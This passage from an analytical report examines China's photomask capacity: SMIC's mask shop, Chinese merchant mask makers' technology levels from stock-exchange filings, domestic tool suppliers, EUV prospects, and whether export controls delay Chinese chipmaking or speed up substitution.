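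Both companies want investors' money, so they have reason to stress how much of the market is still open to them. But they face legal consequences for misleading the stock exchange, and neither gains by exaggerating what SMIC can do. Their accounts also fit the export rules, under which a foreign-owned mask shop would risk a lot by making 7 nm masks for a company on the Entity List.

Little is public about the shop's machines, and the chips don't prove that it has a multi-beam writer. Suppose a 7 nm-class chip needs 20 very dense masks, and each takes a single-beam writer 53 hours, as in the earlier example. One machine would need 44 days to write the set, and five machines would need about nine. A company with a few important designs could accept that delay, but it would become a bigger problem if SMIC had to supply many designs at once or rewrite masks often.

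Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. Hua Hong may therefore soon need masks of the same grade as SMIC's, which would require either SMIC's mask shop to make more of them or a second Chinese shop to reach its level.

Experienced staff could help a second shop reach the same capability. The deputy general manager of Guanshi's mask business has more than 35 years in the field and helped set up mask shops at TSMC, SMIC and three other organisations. The head of its process department has a similar record.

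### The Chinese merchants

Chinese-owned merchants are several generations behind SMIC. The table shows the most advanced chip generation each had served as of its latest disclosure in the two filings.

| Company | In volume production | Announced or in testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanshi | 65 nm, some products | 55 nm with customers; 40 nm line complete; 28 nm tools being set up | Its own filing, March 2026 |
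| Longtu | 90 nm | 65 nm samples; 40–28 nm planned | Its own filing, May 2026 |
| Luxin, part-owned by Newway Photomask | 90 nm | 40 nm samples | Newway's annual report, cited by Longtu |
| Newway Photomask | 180 nm | 150 and 130 nm in small volumes | Its 2025 prospectus, cited by Guanshi |
| Qingyi Photomask | 180 nm | 150 nm in small volumes; 130–65 nm in development | Its disclosures, cited by Guanshi |
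| Disi Microelectronics | 90 nm | 40 nm line opened in 2024; 55 and 40 nm in development | Guanshi |
| Jingrui, part-owned by the chipmaker Nexchip | None yet | 28 nm and above, from 2027 | Longtu |

龙图光罩 (2026), the summary of Longtu's annual report, also gives 90 nm as the company's most advanced product in volume.

These labels can make a company look more advanced than it is, because a mask set for a 65 nm chip contains many easy masks and only a few hard ones. Guanshi does sell 65 nm masks, but it has hardly begun to sell the difficult ones. By the end of February 2026 it had sold 21.9 million yuan of masks, about 80% of them for chips of 180 nm or older. Its 65 nm sales included roughly 800,000 yuan of plain chromium masks but only about 60,000 yuan of phase-shift masks for 193 nm light. That is less than the 210,000 yuan the company plans to charge for a single mask of that type, possibly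 because some early customers bought only partly finished masks.

Announcements about new production lines also need careful reading. Guanshi completed its 40 nm line in March 2025, by which it means that the machines work together and the process is stable. Nearly a year later it had sold no 40 nm masks, and it told the stock exchange that its 40 and 28 nm products had not reached the pilot stage. Longtu says it has finished laying out production equipment for 40 nm, but elsewhere in the same reply it says its present machines can't go below 65 nm and the tools for 40 and 28 nm have not arrived. DIGITIMES reported in July 2024 that Nexchip aimed to mass-produce masks by the end of that year. Almost two years after that report, Longtu counted no Chinese merchant mask maker as a volume seller at 40 or 28 nm.

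Customers take a long time to approve a new supplier. Guanshi says approval normally takes six to nine months, but it sent out its 55 nm masks for approval in March 2025 and still didn't have final results in February 2026. Longtu's estimate of 18 to 24 months for 40 and 28 nm masks looks more realistic. Longtu also expects to spend more than two years buying, installing and adjusting an electron-beam writer. On those figures, a company that ordered its writer in mid-2026 would begin large sales of 28 nm masks in about 2030.

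Three foreign companies, Tekscend, Photronics and DNP, dominate China's merchant market for 40 and 28 nm masks. Guanshi cites an industry estimate that Chinese companies supply about 10% of the country's chip masks and 3% of the high-end ones. Factories can order 28 nm masks from the foreign companies, so the low domestic share doesn't show that China is short of them.

### Chinese blanks, writers and inspection tools

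Longtu's filing also lists what the company buys now and which Chinese suppliers might replace each foreign one.

| Item | Longtu's foreign suppliers | Possible Chinese suppliers | Evidence of actual supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | HOYA, Shin-Etsu | Shanghai Chuanxin, Changsha Shaoguang | Both have sold Longtu lower-grade blanks |
| Electron-beam writers | NuFlare, JEOL | 48th Research Institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC | None given |
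| Developing and etching machines | SUSS MicroTec, Applied Materials | Changzhou Ruize, Jiangsu Leuven | Ruize has supplied equipment |
| Defect inspection tools | KLA | Shanghai Yuwei, Changzhou Weipu | Both have supplied equipment |

The Chinese machines are in Longtu's Zhuhai plant, which makes masks for 130 to 65 nm chips. Longtu doesn't say which masks the machines handle, so their presence doesn't prove that they can inspect a 65 nm phase-shift mask. None of the possible suppliers says it has a volume product for 40 or 28 nm. The closest to a Chinese source of 193 nm blanks is still Lumina, the South Korean business that Fusion bought.

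Electron-beam writers are the weakest point. Longtu calls the CETC institute only a potential supplier, and it intends to buy its 40 and 28 nm writers abroad, though it says it could turn to Chinese toolmakers in an extreme case, after a long period of joint development.

Guanshi depends even more on imports. By the end of 2025 it had received all 31 foreign machines it had ordered, for 1.2 billion yuan. They included three mask writers, six inspection tools and two repair tools, and the main ones came from the United States, Japan and Europe. The last mask writer, for 28 nm masks, arrived in December 2025. A machine of that grade almost certainly meets the control-list thresholds for mask writers, so a foreign government probably licensed the sale. Guanshi says suppliers first examine a customer's owners, staff, finances and skills, then send the details to their own government for review,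 and quote a price only if the customer passes.

Tighter controls on inspection tools would hurt Longtu's planned 40–28 nm line. The company expects to spend 528 million yuan on six DUV inspection tools, compared with 340 million on four writers. Sending these inspection tools to China doesn't require a licence under the American list. Longtu tells the exchange that foreign restrictions mainly concern advanced chips and shouldn't stop its purchases, but warns investors that the restrictions could widen. The MATCH Act, for example, could widen them.

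### How far China has come with EUV

China's work on EUV is much less well documented than its DUV production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The official goal was to produce them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The accounts were anonymous, and a light source is only one part of a scanner. But if the accounts are right, Chinese engineers will soon need EUV masks, at least for tests.

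Both teardown teams describe SMIC's N+3 as a process without EUV. Huawei's plans don't clearly depend on EUV either. The company intends to raise density by stacking layers of transistors, with a jump planned for 2031. Ahmad and Wagner say this jump implies a third stacked layer, some use of EUV, or more aggressive DUV patterning.

#### Coatings and blanks

Chinese laboratories can make EUV mirrors. An institute in Changchun, for example, built an EUV telescope for a weather satellite launched in 2021, and such telescopes use multilayer coatings. But building a telescope doesn't show that a laboratory can reach the low defect levels a mask blank needs. Better evidence would be a published defect count for a Chinese blank at a stated sensitivity, like the figures SEMATECH gave in 2012.

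The commercial filings don't suggest that such a product is close. The most advanced masks that Guanshi and Longtu plan to make are for immersion DUV scanners, and Fusion's blank business is also limited to DUV. Guanshi cites forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 40–50% of the country's masks for mature processes by 2030 but less than 5% of those for advanced ones, especially EUV.

#### Actinic inspection

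A laboratory can use a synchrotron instead of Lasertec's machine to look at an EUV mask with EUV light, as researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California do. China has its own synchrotrons, and using them would let Chinese scientists study how particular defects print.

It wouldn't let them inspect masks for production. If each image covered a square 30 micrometres wide and took five seconds, the largest standard pattern would need about 15 million images, which would take nearly two and a half years. A production tool needs a bright, compact EUV source and a fast stage, so progress on a Chinese scanner could speed up inspection as well as pellicle testing.

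### Are mask controls what holds China back?

China currently can't produce EUV chips because it lacks EUV scanners, and it still couldn't if Japan approved every Chinese order for EUV blanks. The controls on EUV masks, blanks and inspection tools may slow research, but they aren't currently reducing production.

The mask controls would begin to matter if a Chinese scanner worked. Engineers could print their first test patterns with poor masks, because those tests would mainly check whether the optics and stage work. But making large chips in volume would require good blanks and a way to find buried defects. Signs that the controls had begun to matter would include a scanner standing idle for lack of masks, test wafers whose faults came mainly from the blank, or repeated Chinese attempts to buy foreign blanks and coating machines.

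DUV is harder to judge, because China has the scanners and uses the masks every day. A shortage could come from export controls, fast-growing demand, a lack of skilled staff or customers' slow approval of new suppliers. The industry association SEMI expects the number of 12-inch wafer factories in mainland China to rise from 29 in 2024 to 71 in 2027, according to Guanshi.

| Evidence | What would point to mask controls | What is known |
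|---|---|---|
| Delivery of tools | Listed tools reach China much later than Taiwan, but unlisted ones don't | Guanshi reports 18–48 months for key tools; Longtu expects 12–18 months for an electron-beam writer |
| Waiting time for masks | Chinese factories wait longer than others for the same grade | No good public figures |
| Mask prices | A Chinese premium for fine masks but not for coarse ones | Guanshi plans to charge 260,000 yuan for its finest masks, but has sold none |
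| Chip yields | Many faults repeat in the same place in every exposure | Not public |
| Spare capacity | Chinese mask shops are full and can't buy more machines | Longtu's new plant ran at 33% of capacity in 2025 |

The comparison of delivery times would be the most useful because it accounts for ordinary delays. Photronics also waits a year or more for some tools, so a long wait in China is by itself weak evidence of a licensing delay. If a Chinese mask shop orders an export-controlled mask writer and an uncontrolled inspection tool, problems with money and staff should affect both orders similarly. If only the mask writer arrived late, and the same model reached a Taiwanese shop on time, licensing would be the most likely cause.

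Chip yields could also help show how much SMIC loses to mask flaws, which repeat in the same place each time a mask is used, unlike marks from dust or uneven etching. Better masks would help SMIC a great deal if mask flaws caused most of its losses, but easing the mask controls would do little for its output if most came from dust or etching.

The figures so far suggest that export controls are not the main obstacle at 28 nm and above. Guanshi got its machines. Longtu's plant had plenty of spare capacity, though it opened only in March 2025 and was still winning customers. Phase-shift masks brought Longtu about 2 million yuan that year, less than 1% of its mask sales. Easier imports of mask writers would not help Longtu sell many more 90 nm phase-shift masks while it is short of customers for them.

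Below 28 nm, the controls probably do matter for merchant mask makers. Longtu attributes the absence of independent Chinese companies from this market both to foreign companies' head start, with their capital and established supply chains, and to trade restrictions, including export controls. It doesn't say which matters more. SMIC's in-house production shows that a large company can overcome these obstacles with experience, money and perhaps machines acquired before the controls.

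The higher cost of SMIC's newest chips is mainly evidence of limited access to scanners. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the extra patterning to the lack of EUV, not to a shortage of masks. Restricting EUV scanners makes DUV masks more valuable to China.

### Delay or faster substitution

One view is that export controls delay Chinese chipmaking. The best evidence is that little of the equipment that is hardest to make has a Chinese replacement. After three years of wider controls, Longtu could name only a potential Chinese supplier of electron-beam writers, and Guanshi had imported all its key machines. SMIC's N+3 chips reached phones in late 2025, about five years after TSMC began making N6 in volume. Most of that gap comes from restrictions on scanners and other factory tools, so it doesn't measure the effect of the mask controls. But if a Chinese EUV scanner appears, its developers will still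 need suitable blanks and inspection tools, and the mask controls could then add to the delay.

The opposing view is that controls give Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to replace imports. Its supporters can point to plenty of new investment. Guanshi's project will cost 1.9 billion yuan and Longtu's next line about the same, while Jingrui's project is budgeted at 6 billion. Both filings cite the need for a secure domestic supply as a reason to invest, and the government offers tax relief for mask making. Longtu's plant also uses Chinese inspection tools, which can improve with use.

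Some of this would have happened without export controls. Guanshi began planning its mask business in 2021, before the American controls of October 2022, and China was already subsidising its chip industry. Replacing imports can also create new dependence. A Chinese factory that stops importing masks from Japan may buy them from a local mask maker that uses Japanese and American machines. In the short run this gives foreign governments more influence over mask making in China, since they can block sales of new mask writers, software updates and spare parts.

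According to Longtu's list, Chinese companies have delivered DUV inspection tools, which foreign suppliers can often sell without a licence, but not electron-beam writers, most of which need one. This suggests that controls are not the main reason for substitution, since if they were, Chinese suppliers should have advanced fastest in the goods that are hardest to import. The evidence is weak, because writers are also harder to build. A fairer test would follow one product before and after a government listed it, such as DUV inspection tools if Japan and the United States controlled them. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers quickly under such controls, but Chinese mask shops might have to use worse machines for years.
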